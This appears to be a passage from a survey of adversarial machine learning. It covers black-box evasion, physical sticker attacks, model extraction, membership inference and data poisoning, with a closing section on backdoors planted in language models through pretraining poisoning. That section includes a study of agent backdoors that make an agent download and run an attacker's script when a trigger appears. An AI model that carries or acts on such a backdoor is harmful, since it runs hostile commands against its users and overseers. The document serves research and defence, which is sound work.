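If the service returns only the top answer, the attacker can't see the target label's probability on an ordinary photograph of something else. The program therefore starts with a photograph of the target class, gradually blends in the image the attacker wants to disguise, and adjusts the pixels so that the target label stays on top. If the service also withholds scores, the program adds small random noise to the current image 50 times and counts how often the target label stays on top. This count substitutes for the missing probability, and each estimate takes 50 queries.

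Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition, charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 predictions after the first 2,500. At that price, the median attack would cost about $22 per image if the model returned all the probabilities and about $6,500 if it returned only labels.

Ilyas and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned scores for a varying number of labels from an unpublished list. They produced an image that looked like a photograph of skiers, but the service labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%. This was a single example, and its perturbation budget was twice the earlier one. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimates that the attack took about 20,000 queries.

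### Following the decision boundary

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced an attack that does not need a score. It starts from an image that the classifier already labels differently from the original image, such as random noise or a photograph of the target class, and moves it towards the original without crossing the decision boundary, where the label changes.

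Each step begins with a random sideways move that keeps the same distance from the original. If the label is still wrong, the program moves slightly closer to the original and checks again. It rejects any move that restores the correct label. If the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of the sideways moves, about half of them should keep the label wrong. The program therefore shrinks the moves when far fewer than half succeed.

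The final changes were about as small as those from the best attacks with full access to the network. However, the attack converged slowly, needing an average of 1.2 million predictions per image on ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier. It produced convincing images much sooner. In one example, after about 10,000 predictions, an image of a Dalmatian had become one that people would clearly call a cat, but the network still classified it as a Dalmatian. Brendel and colleagues also fooled two Clarifai models, one for brands and one for celebrities, using only the top name each returned. These models were harder to attack than the ImageNet networks, and some of the altered images had slightly noticeable noise.

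*HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) uses labels more efficiently. It finds a point on the boundary by repeatedly halving the gap between a correctly labelled image and a wrongly labelled one. Then it samples random points nearby and checks which side each falls on to estimate the direction that leads deeper into the wrong region. When any wrong label counted as success, 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10 brought about 70% of the adversarial images within 8 levels of the original at every pixel. The older boundary walk needed 20,000 queries to do as well. On ImageNet, 1,000 queries brought about half the images within 16 levels, but getting a chosen label took 10,000 to 20,000 queries.

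Later attacks need even fewer queries. *ADBA* (2024) compares two directions without locating the boundary along either one. It tries both at the same distance, and if only one fools the model, that direction is better. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent attacks usually need fewer than 1,000 queries. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) reports 100% success against ResNet-50 with a limit of 3,500 queries per image, while most competing attacks were allowed 10,000.

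### Training a substitute

An attacker can also use queries to train a private imitation of the target, use the imitation's gradients to craft inputs that fool it, and rely on those inputs to fool the target too. Papernot, Jha and colleagues demonstrated this in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) on MetaMind, a service that trained networks on its customers' data. They uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits and received access to a classifier with 94.97% accuracy, but no information about its design. Their attack used only the labels the classifier returned.

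Papernot and colleagues began with 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. MetaMind labelled these, and the researchers trained a small substitute network on the labels. They then made a new version of each image by changing every pixel's value by 0.1 in the direction that most affected the substitute's score for that image's label. MetaMind labelled the new images too, and the researchers retrained the substitute. Each round doubled the number of images, so six rounds took it from 100 to 6,400. Choosing images this way concentrates queries where the labels change. When the researchers used random noise instead, the substitute failed to learn.

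The finished substitute was only 67.00% accurate, but MetaMind misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples built against the substitute. Starting from 150 standard test digits instead of homemade ones raised the substitute's accuracy to 81.20% and the attack's success rate to 84.24%. A mediocre classifier can serve as the substitute if its decision boundaries are in roughly the right places.

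The same method worked on models trained by Amazon and Google. After only 800 queries, with a linear classifier as the substitute, the attack succeeded 96.19% of the time against Amazon's model and 88.94% of the time against Google's.

These were easy targets. Recognising digits is a simple task, Amazon's model was linear, and the attack could change each pixel by 0.3 of its range, which is plainly visible. Brendel and colleagues objected in 2017 that nobody had shown the method to work on natural photographs. Researchers have since extended it to photographs, but this takes more queries. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) uses image generators to help build substitutes and tests the resulting attacks on CIFAR-10 and other photographic datasets. In one comparison, the best earlier method succeeded 55.43% of the time with 150,000 queries, and the new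 method did considerably better.

An attacker with suitable training data can build adversarial examples without querying the target. Ilyas and colleagues describe such an attack on Clarifai, which used several ImageNet networks as substitutes. Only 18% of the examples made Clarifai give the intended wrong answer. Transfer is much less reliable when the attacker needs a particular label, because two networks may misclassify the same altered image differently. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) lists later improvements, including attacking several substitutes at once and randomly varying the input during the search, so that the result depends less on the quirks of one network. Success still depends on how closely the substitutes resemble the target.

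### What hidden scores, rate limits and monitoring prevent

Hiding the scores blocks direct gradient estimation, but it is a weaker defence than it appeared in 2018. In tests by Ilyas and colleagues, it raised the median number of queries an attack needed from 11,550 to 2.7 million. Attacks that follow the decision boundary have since removed most of that advantage. Hiding scores also does nothing against the substitute attack used on MetaMind, because that attack never relied on them.

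Limiting queries or charging for each one works best against attackers who must query the target again for every image. An attacker who trains a substitute model queries the target only during training, then uses the substitute to prepare attacks on many images. Papernot and colleagues used 800 queries to prepare attacks on 10,000 digits. Neither measure hinders an attacker who already has a good substitute and can prepare attacks without querying the target.

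Monitoring should hinder boundary-following attacks most, since they send long runs of nearly identical images on which the label keeps flipping. *HopSkipJumpAttack* suggests restricting queries near the boundary, or answering "unknown" when the classifier has low confidence. The queries used to train a substitute model also follow a pattern, because each is a slightly altered copy of an earlier one. Papernot and colleagues argue that several colluding users could avoid detection by dividing the queries among themselves, though they didn't test this. Vassilev and colleagues, discussing model theft, likewise warn that determined and well-funded attackers can get around both query limits and the detection of suspicious queries.

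### Fooling cameras with physical objects

All of these attacks assume that the attacker can send the classifier an exact file. Someone trying to fool a classifier that gets its images from a camera has to change an object in front of the camera, and the printer, lens, light and viewing angle all distort the pattern before it reaches the classifier.

In 2016, face recognition researchers found that when they controlled every pixel of a face, they could fool a network by changing the pixels by an average of 1.7 levels out of 255. But printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 levels, which would obscure such a small change.

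They therefore put a visible pattern on eyeglass frames, which covered about 6.5% of the image. They searched for a single pattern that worked on many photographs of the same wearer. At each step of the search, they shifted the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees so that the pattern would tolerate small movements. Extra terms in the loss penalised abrupt changes of colour and colours that the printer could not produce.

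In digital tests, the frames always stopped the networks from recognising the wearer. They also made a network that could recognise 2,622 celebrities misidentify the wearer as a randomly chosen celebrity in 91.67% of attempts. The researchers then printed frames on glossy paper and wore them at a fixed distance from a camera, in a room without outside windows. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, describe these physical attacks as successful but note that pose, distance and lighting hardly varied.

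Road signs are a harder case because a car sees them from changing positions. Eykholt and colleagues designed black and white stickers to make a classifier read a stop sign as "Speed Limit 45". They photographed signs at various distances, angles and light levels, added computer-generated variations, and searched for one pattern with a low average loss for the target label over all these images. They first searched over the whole sign to find the areas where changes had the most effect, then searched again with the pattern confined to those areas, in shapes that resembled graffiti.

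In the stationary tests, the classifier gave the target label in 100% of the images of the sign, taken from a range of distances and angles. In video from a car driving towards the sign, it gave that label in 84.8% of the sampled frames. Against a second classifier, trained on German road signs, the sticker attack succeeded in 80% of the stationary conditions and 87.5% of the frames.

The experiment by Eykholt and colleagues is good evidence that an adversarial pattern can survive changes of viewpoint, but much weaker evidence about self-driving cars. They built both classifiers themselves, had full access to their parameters, and gave them pictures already cropped to the sign. Neither classifier controlled the car. A self-driving car has to find the sign in the scene first, then combine many frames into one decision. If it used the most common label, misclassifying 84.8% of frames would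 be enough to mislead it, but a cautious design might brake after a few frames showing a stop sign.

*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the stickers did not fool object detectors, which locate things in a scene as well as naming them. Detectors are harder to fool because they examine many overlapping regions at different scales, and an attack has to work in all the relevant ones. But Eykholt and colleagues later extended their method to a detector called YOLO, and Vassilev and colleagues describe another attack, ShapeShifter, that was designed for detectors from the start. Vassilev and colleagues also list autonomous vehicles swerving into oncoming lanes among the well-known effects of adversarial images, so the evidence on vehicles isn't limited to sign classifiers.

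*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) shows that an attacker can make a model misread objects by putting a sticker with carefully designed dots on the camera. The attacker doesn't have to alter each object but does need access to the camera.

### Copying the model

Model extraction means using queries to learn a model's parameters or design, or to build a copy that behaves like it. For a simple model, this can be ordinary algebra. Suppose a two-class linear classifier takes a CIFAR-10-sized image and returns the probability *p* of "cat". Then

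ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w* · *x* + *b*,

where *w* is the list of 3,072 weights and *b* is the bias. A completely black image, with every entry 0, reveals *b*. An image with a single entry set to 1 reveals that entry's weight plus *b*. So 3,073 queries recover every parameter, apart from rounding errors.

Recovering a deep network's exact parameters is impossible in general, because different parameters can produce the same behaviour. For example, swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes the parameter list but none of the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues add that even finding a functionally equivalent network is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. However, a good approximation may be enough for an attacker.

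The substitutes of Papernot and colleagues are approximations of this kind. Against a digit-recognising network that the researchers had trained themselves, an improved version of the method produced a copy that agreed with 89.28% of the target's labels on the test images. They then had the program extend only a random sample of its images in the later rounds, which cuts the queries over ten rounds from 102,400 to 3,600. Agreement fell to 82.90%. The attacks on MetaMind succeeded with copies no better than this, though such a copy would be a poor replacement for a commercial product.

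Model extraction is often a step towards other attacks. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) describes how a stolen copy helps an attacker build adversarial examples and recover training data. Operators may therefore have a reason to protect a model even if they consider the model itself worthless to thieves.

### Learning about the training data

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training set. ("Inference" here means deducing a fact, not running a model.) Membership can be sensitive even if the attacker already has the whole record. For example, if a hospital trained a model only on patients with a rare disease, membership reveals the diagnosis.

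The attack works because training lowers the model's loss more on the training examples than on other records. The simplest version computes the model's loss on the record and classifies the record as a member if the loss is below a threshold, such as the average loss on training examples. If that average is 0.05, a record whose correct label gets 99% probability has a loss of 0.01 and is classified as a member, while one whose correct label gets 80% has a loss of 0.22 and is not.

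Some records are easy, though, and any competent model would give them a low loss. More elaborate attacks correct for this by training "shadow models", which imitate the target but have training sets the attacker knows exactly. The attacker uses them to learn how models typically respond to a record when they have trained on it and when they haven't. Early versions could require thousands of shadow models. Vassilev and colleagues describe later methods that need far fewer, including one that trains only a single additional model. Returning labels without probabilities is not a complete defence, because some versions of the attack need only labels.

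Average accuracy is a misleading measure of membership inference attacks, which try to identify whose data was used to train a model. Suppose an attacker tests a million people, including all 1,000 patients in a training set. A test that catches half the patients and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else produces 500 correct matches and 9,990 false ones. A test that catches only 5% of the patients but wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 others produces 50 correct matches and about 10 false ones. A person flagged by the second test is therefore much more likely to have been in the training set. For this reason, researchers compare attacks at very low false-positive rates.

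Training-data extraction gets a generative model to produce training records, so the attacker doesn't need a candidate record to test, as membership inference requires. Neural networks can memorise individual training examples, and a model that writes text may repeat a memorised passage, including private details. The attacker collects many outputs and then has to tell memorised passages from newly composed ones, which is a membership inference problem. Wang and Luan credit Carlini et al. (2021) with showing that extraction reduces to membership inference in this way. Better membership tests therefore also make extraction more effective.

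Attackers can also try to learn facts about the training set as a whole. In property inference, they might try to learn the proportion of a company's customers who belong to a certain group. Model inversion reconstructs a typical member of a class, such as a recognisable face, without necessarily recovering any training photograph.

### Using up time and energy

Energy-latency attacks use inputs that make a model perform as much computation as possible. The model's answer may still be correct, but other users have to wait and the operator pays for the computation. These attacks on availability require only query access, and Vassilev and colleagues note that researchers have developed versions for many image and language tasks.

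Some models are more exposed than others to inputs chosen to increase their computation. The linear CIFAR-10 classifier performs 30,720 multiplications for any image, so no choice of pixels makes it do more. In many other models, the amount of computation depends on the input. A language model generates its answer piece by piece, and each piece requires another pass through the network. If it produces 50 words a second, a one-word answer takes 0.02 seconds and a 5,000-word answer takes 100 seconds. Some image classifiers save time by stopping early on easy pictures, but an attacker can search for pictures that never trigger the early stop. Some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, but an attacker can reduce the savings with an input that activates as many units as possible.

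The search can use the same techniques as evasion, with response time or energy use replacing the loss. An attacker who can only send queries can time the answers, keep the slowest inputs and vary them further. A limit on requests per user helps against ordinary denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with requests. It helps less here, because each request may use thousands of times more resources than a normal one. A limit on computation per request addresses the problem more directly, but it also cuts off honest users whose questions need long answers.

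## Poisoning: attacks on what a model learns from

Unlike the attacks described so far, poisoning changes a model's parameters. The attacker adds or alters training data, or tampers directly with the parameters or their training updates. Vassilev and colleagues, who build on the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), distinguish four kinds. Availability poisoning makes the model worse on nearly every input. Targeted poisoning changes its output on a few inputs the attacker has chosen. Backdoor poisoning plants a behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Model poisoning alters the parameters or updates directly.

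### One problem inside another

An attacker who supplies training data cannot choose the parameters. The attacker chooses some data, the learner fits a model to everything it has, and the attacker's gain depends on the fitted model. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, write this as two nested optimisation problems. In slightly simplified notation:

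choose *P* to maximise *A*(*T*, *ŵ*), where *ŵ* is the *w* that minimises *L*(*D* ∪ *P*, *w*).

Here *D* is the unpoisoned training data, *P* the poison, *L* the training loss and *ŵ* the fitted parameters. *A* measures the attacker's gain on a set of inputs *T*. For an availability attack, *T* is a representative sample of clean data and *A* is the model's error on it. For a targeted attack, *T* contains only the chosen inputs. The attacker also faces limits on *P*, such as the number of examples or how unusual each one may look.

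Evasion has one level, because the parameters stay fixed while the attacker searches. In poisoning, every candidate *P* gives a different *ŵ*, so testing one properly means retraining the model. Retraining is easy if the model is an average of some numbers, but a large neural network needs a full training run for each candidate, so attackers rely on shortcuts. They may optimise the poison against a small substitute model and hope that it transfers, or write examples that seem likely to teach the behaviour they want.

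### Moving a mean

Suppose a detector learns from 1,000 measurements with a mean of 0 and accepts any new measurement within 1 of that mean. An attacker who wants it to accept a measurement of 2 has to move the mean to 1.

If the detector adds every point it receives to its training set, one point is enough. A point at 1,001 gives a mean of (1,000 × 0 + 1,001) / 1,001 = 1.

If the detector keeps only the points it accepts, and retrains after each one, the attacker's best move is always a point exactly 1 above the current mean. The first such point moves the mean by 1/1,001, the second by 1/1,002, and so on, since the training set keeps growing. The attacker needs enough points *M* that

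1/1,001 + 1/1,002 + … + 1/(1,000 + *M*) ≥ 1,

which first happens at *M* = 1,720.

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, analysed this attack for data with any number of dimensions. They found that to shift a detector trained on *N* initial points by *D* times its radius, the attacker needs at least *N*(*e*ᴰ − 1) points. For this example the formula gives 1,718, which is close to the sum. The number of points needed grows exponentially with distance, to about 6,400 for a shift of 2 radii and about 19,100 for a shift of 3.

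The attacker needs more points when the model is retrained less often. With ten retrainings, bringing the mean to 1 takes about 1,870 points. With two, it takes 3,000 (1,000 at 1, then 2,000 at 1.5). With only one, no number of accepted points is enough, because none of them lies beyond 1.

Barreno and colleagues assume that all the new data comes from the attacker, which favours the attacker. If honest points centred at 0 also keep arriving, they pull the mean back. An attacker who supplies a tenth of the new data can then hold the mean at no more than about 0.11, where the upward pull of 0.1 × 1 equals the downward pull of 0.9 × 0.11. So the attacker's share of the data can matter more than the total number of poisoned points.

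### How much corruption a learner can tolerate

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved a limit on the share of corrupted training data that any learning algorithm can tolerate, however much data and computing power it has. In their model, an adversary controls each training example with probability β and can replace it with anything. A learner can guarantee an error below ε on clean data from any distribution only if β is less than ε/(1 + ε). For an error of 10%, the limit is 9.1%, or 1 example in 11.

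The proof constructs two situations that look identical to the learner. Suppose two rules for sorting mail disagree only about invoices and newsletters. The first rule treats invoices as wanted and newsletters as spam, and the second does the opposite. If the first rule is correct and invoices make up 10% of wanted mail, the adversary replaces 1 in 11 of the "wanted" examples with newsletters. Those examples are then 10/11 × 10% = 9.1% invoices and 9.1% newsletters. If the second rule is correct and newsletters make up 10% of wanted mail, the adversary inserts invoices instead and produces the same mixture. The same method works on the spam examples. The learner therefore can't tell which rule is correct, and choosing the wrong one misclassifies 10% of wanted mail.

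Random mistakes do much less harm. Kearns and Li cite an earlier result that, for some families of rules, efficient algorithms can still learn when almost half the labels are wrong at random.

Vassilev and colleagues list this 1988 work among the early evasion attacks, which seems to be a mistake. The adversary corrupts the training examples, and the learner is then judged by its error on clean data. Barreno and colleagues correctly describe it as a result about training data.

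In this model, the adversary can corrupt only a random subset of the examples. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) study a "nasty" adversary who also chooses which examples to corrupt. How the two adversaries compare depends heavily on whether the learner must handle every data distribution or only one known distribution.

Kearns and Li's bound applies to average error. An attacker who wants a wrong answer only on one photograph, or only when a trigger is present, may need to poison far fewer than 1 in 11 training examples.

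### Degrading the whole model

SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, learns from how often words appear in spam and in legitimate mail. In a 2008 attack that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers composed spam containing long sequences of words typical of legitimate mail. Suppose "meeting" appears in 50 of 1,000 legitimate messages and in 1 of 1,000 spam messages. A message with that word is 98% likely to be legitimate, if the two kinds of mail are equally common. After the attacker adds 100 spam messages containing "meeting", the word appears in 101 of 1,100 spam messages, or 9.2%, against 5% of legitimate ones, so it now counts as evidence of spam. If this happens to enough words, the filter blocks so much legitimate mail that people stop using it. The attacker doesn't have to falsify any labels, because recipients will mark the messages as spam.

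A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. The boundary depends only on the training points on the margin, inside it or on the wrong side, so one well-placed point can move it a long way. In 2012, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov used this to tackle the two-level problem directly in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. They trained the model on 100 handwritten digits to distinguish, for example, 7s from 1s. Then they added a picture of a 7 with the label "1" and optimised its pixels.

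As long as the same training points stay on the margin, the boundary moves smoothly as the picture changes, so a formula can give the slope of the loss on 500 held-out digits with respect to each pixel of the poisoned picture. The program takes a small step up that slope, refits the model and repeats. In the runs that Biggio and colleagues show, one picture raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, much more than the wrong label did alone. The changes had straightened the lower part of the 7, making it look more like a 1. However, the training sets were tiny, the results varied a lot from run to run, and the attacker knew all the training data.

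### Changing the answer for chosen inputs

The attack on support vector machines also requires control of the label, which Biggio and colleagues consider an important practical limitation. People or trusted software often assign the labels. An attacker who does control them can easily make a model misclassify one photograph by submitting several copies of it with the wrong label.

Most research on targeted poisoning therefore studies clean-label attacks, in which every poisoned example has a label that a careful person would accept. This assumption is realistic for malware detection because attackers can submit files to services that collect malware, and antivirus software then labels those files.

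One clean-label method is feature collision. Suppose an attacker wants a network to classify a particular photograph of a cat as a dog. The attacker slightly changes the pixels of a dog photograph until it produces almost the same activity in the network's last hidden layer as the cat photograph does. Anyone who checks the altered picture still sees a dog and labels it "dog". If a developer then fine-tunes the network, meaning that they continue training it on new data, and that data includes the altered picture, the final layer learns to classify that pattern of activity as "dog". The cat photograph produces nearly the same pattern, so the network classifies it as a dog too.

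Feature collision depends on the earlier layers staying much the same, and *Wild Patterns Reloaded* lists most such attacks under fine-tuning. When the developer trains a new network from scratch, the attacker can't know how its hidden layers will respond. Gradient alignment suits this case better. It alters the poisoned images so that training on them changes the network's parameters in the same direction as training it to give the wrong answer for the target. Vassilev and colleagues consider one such attack, Witches' Brew, the state of the art. They also note that researchers have tested nearly all these methods only on images.

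### Planting a backdoor

BadNets, from 2017, was the first backdoor poisoning attack. It added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to a class of the attacker's choice. Apart from the patch, the poisoned images look like frogs and ships mislabelled "truck". The easiest way for training to reduce the loss on them is to teach the network to associate the patch strongly with "truck". At inference time, the network classifies any image with the patch as a truck and other images normally. To exploit the backdoor, someone must therefore also present the patch, called the trigger, to the deployed model.

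Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor, because test images don't contain the patch. Later attacks made the trigger harder to notice. Vassilev and colleagues describe triggers that change position, spread over the whole image, or imitate a natural reflection. Sunglasses and earrings have served as triggers for face recognition, so an attacker can activate such a backdoor by wearing them in front of a camera. Clean-label backdoors also exist, but they usually require more poisoned examples.

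### Tampering with parameters and updates

Model poisoning is a particular danger in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Each participant trains a copy on their own data and sends the resulting changes to a server, which averages them. With 100 participants, averaging reduces any one participant's change to a hundredth of its size. A malicious participant can compensate by multiplying the change by 100 before sending it.

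Servers can exclude updates that differ too much from the others, but an attacker can search for a harmful update that stays close to the honest ones. Vassilev and colleagues report that motivated attackers get past these defences. However, an attacker usually has to control a large percentage of the participants to degrade the shared model. Most backdoors fade if the malicious participants stop taking part, although they last longer when the attacker puts them in the parameters that training uses least.

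An attacker with access to the training code may not need to alter the data or updates. One attack manipulates dropout, the random choice of which units to switch off temporarily during training, and makes the model less accurate on selected classes.

### Getting poison into the training set

All these attacks require the attacker to have some influence over training. The documented cases outside research mostly involve systems that kept learning after their release. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its Twitter chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours, after users shaped its behavior through conversation. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family to a malware-sharing platform, causing the VirusTotal service to misclassify that family.

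*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measured a different weakness, which affects models trained on web data. Many large image collections are only lists of web addresses with captions. Anyone training on one downloads the images later, after some of the domains have expired. An attacker can buy an expired domain and serve different images from the same addresses. The attack is called split-view poisoning because the people who compiled the list and those who download the images see different content.

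At least 0.01% of each collection was available for $60 a year or less. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 of its 408 million images. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it came out, because 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total. Carlini and colleagues bought six domains per collection and recorded the requests they received. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they returned only error messages.

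To measure how much harm this could do, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model that matches images to text. Someone who buys domains can't change the captions, so they picked images whose captions already mentioned the class they wanted. With 0.00025% of the data poisoned, the model gave a chosen photograph the wrong class in 60% of attempts. They also tried to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, flag a chosen image, and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

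Wikipedia has a different vulnerability. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but training sets use snapshots of the encyclopedia, which Wikipedia made on the 1st and 20th of each month. The snapshot program goes through the articles in a known order at a steady speed, so an attacker can predict when it will reach an article and edit the article just before, leaving editors too little time to undo the change before the program copies it.

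Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used the domain attack, by searching for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. They found none in LAION-400M. In another collection they found one, but it belonged to a domain trader who was showing advertisements. As of 2023, they knew of no real poisoning of a web-scale training set.

### A few hundred documents

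*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their percentage of the training data. Researchers used to measure the percentage, which makes larger models seem safer, because 0.1% of a larger training set is more text than most attackers could plant.

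They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models got about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of training text per parameter, and the others got half or double that. The researchers wanted the models to write gibberish after a trigger and normal text otherwise. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 of these documents into the training data and measured the perplexity of the models' output, which is high when each next token is hard to predict.

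The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. With 250, perplexity after the trigger rose by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already means noticeably damaged text. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. This more than 20-fold drop in the poisoned share had little effect on the result.

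Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

This is consistent with Kearns and Li's bound. Almost no ordinary text contains the trigger, so a model can be very accurate on average and still have a backdoor that works every time.

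Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the study did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a more harmful behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script controlled by the attacker.

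Some of the poison was fake conversations that demonstrated the behaviour. The rest was ordinary-looking documents, such as change logs and forum answers, which stated that the trigger calls for the command. The documents worked better than the conversations in most configurations. One trigger was a string of rare characters that an attacker would have to plant where the agent reads it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which an employee of that company might type without the attacker's involvement. The table shows how often the agents produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts, after training on the documents and all the clean post-training.

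| Parameters | Company name in a file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

So backdoors can survive clean post-training, and in this experiment the larger models were more vulnerable. The rates look high because they count a set of 32 attempts as a success if at least one works. A chance of about 8% per attempt would be enough to give 92.7%. But an attacker may well get that many attempts, because an agent can encounter the trigger many times.

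At 0.1% of the data, the poison also came to about 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times the amount in the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used. The 4-billion-parameter model still sometimes ran the command when only 0.0005% of the data, or about 500,000 tokens, was poisoned. That suggests a small number of documents can plant even a complicated behaviour, but not reliably. All the models trained on the same amount of data, so the experiment can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their percentage matters for this kind of backdoor.

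An attacker might be able to reach 0.1%. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that well-timed edits could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a common training set for language models. (Planting text in a database that a model searches while answering is a separate attack, because it leaves the parameters unchanged.)

The number 250 also shouldn't be applied to attacks meant to make a model worse in general. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies that kind of damage by adding gibberish or unwanted French translations to the training text and measuring perplexity on clean text. It finds that how the damage scales depends on the regime.

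### Defences and their limits

Availability poisoning usually causes a noticeable drop in accuracy, though developers would rather find the poison before training. Accuracy tests are little help in detecting backdoors. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

**Filtering** removes suspicious examples before or during training. One early method, designed for spam filters, trains the model with and without each example and rejects those that reduce accuracy. It does not reject backdoor examples that leave accuracy unchanged. A later method called TRIM assumes that poisoned points fit the model worse than clean ones. It fits a model, keeps the training points with the smallest errors, refits the model to those, and repeats.

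Carnerero-Cano and colleagues defeat such filters by giving the attacker a second goal, which is to make the poisoned points hard to detect. Each point then does less damage, so the attacker uses more of them, just as the moving-mean attack uses 1,720 acceptable points instead of one at 1,001. Their attack got past the published defences for regression (models that predict a number) without the attacker knowing which defence was in use, and in some cases the model did worse with the defence than without it. Many of these defences also have to be told in advance what fraction of the data is poisoned, which developers rarely know. Their own filter doesn't need this fraction. It scores each point by how uncertain the model's prediction is there, and it improves on earlier defences when the poison is stealthy and plentiful. The attack requires poisoning a large share of the training data, which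 is most plausible when the data comes from many identical sensors with the same security hole.

**Robust statistics** are calculations that a few extreme values can't distort much. If the detector used the median of its 1,000 points instead of the mean, a point at 1,001 would hardly affect it. The attacker couldn't move the median outside the range of the clean points without supplying at least as many points as there were clean ones. This protection weakens in high dimensions. Suppose 1% of the data is poison and each example has 10,000 independent, normally distributed measurements. The attacker can shift the median of each measurement by only about 0.013 standard deviations, but together the shifts move the medians a distance of √10,000 × 0.013 = 1.3 standard deviations.

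Voting provably limits the influence of each training example. The developer divides the training data into, say, 100 parts, trains a model on each, and uses the most common answer. One poisoned example can affect only one model. If the vote between two answers is 70 to 30, changing 19 votes still leaves a majority of 51 to 49, so inserting 19 examples into the training set cannot change the result. But 250 documents could reach all 100 models, and each model learns from only a hundredth of the data.

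**Backdoor detection** examines the data or the finished model. Some methods look for training examples that produce unusual activity in the network's hidden layers. They work best when there is a lot of poison, and two of them failed against clean-label backdoors in malware detectors. Other methods try to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a pattern that reliably sends test images to one class. These methods generally assume a fixed pattern in a fixed place, so a trigger that moves or changes with the image can defeat them. Others train a second classifier to recognise models with backdoors, but it needs thousands of example models to learn from. Vassilev and colleagues also cite the more basic problem that, without some assumption about the attack, nothing distinguishes a backdoor from a natural feature of the data. If every truck in the training set happened to have the same badge,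 a network would learn the badge just as it would learn a planted patch.

Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues tested a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and its success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 additional training steps. But the agents' backdoors lost little or nothing in the later stages of clean post-training. Filtering out the poisoned text before training would also be difficult, because Hu and colleagues wrote much of it as ordinary technical prose with no fixed format to search for.

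**Recorded hashes** are the most direct defence against attackers who buy expired domains. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one bit of the file changes. The people who compile a collection publish a hash for each image, and the download program discards any image that no longer matches. After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, six of the ten collections adopted these checks. Two older collections had already published hashes, but nearly all the download programs did not check them.

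The check also rejects harmless changes, such as a website resizing its pictures. In LAION-400M, about 183 million images had changed within roughly nine months, and none of the changes the researchers examined looked malicious. A looser fingerprint that tolerates resizing would keep more of these images, but an attacker can design a different picture that matches it. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues recommend taking articles in random order, or holding back recent edits until moderators have had time to reverse the bad ones. The delay helps only if moderators notice the bad edits. Similarly, hashes don't catch an image that was already poisoned when the collection's compilers first saw it, because its hash will match.

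## How inference-time attacks differ from poisoning

In 2006, Barreno and colleagues divided attacks on learning systems by whether the attacker influences training. A causative attack alters training through the training data. An exploratory attack does not affect training and works by other means, such as probing the finished model for intrusions it misses. They combined this division with two others to get eight kinds of attack: whether the attack targets particular inputs or is indiscriminate, and whether it lets harmful inputs through or makes the system unusable.

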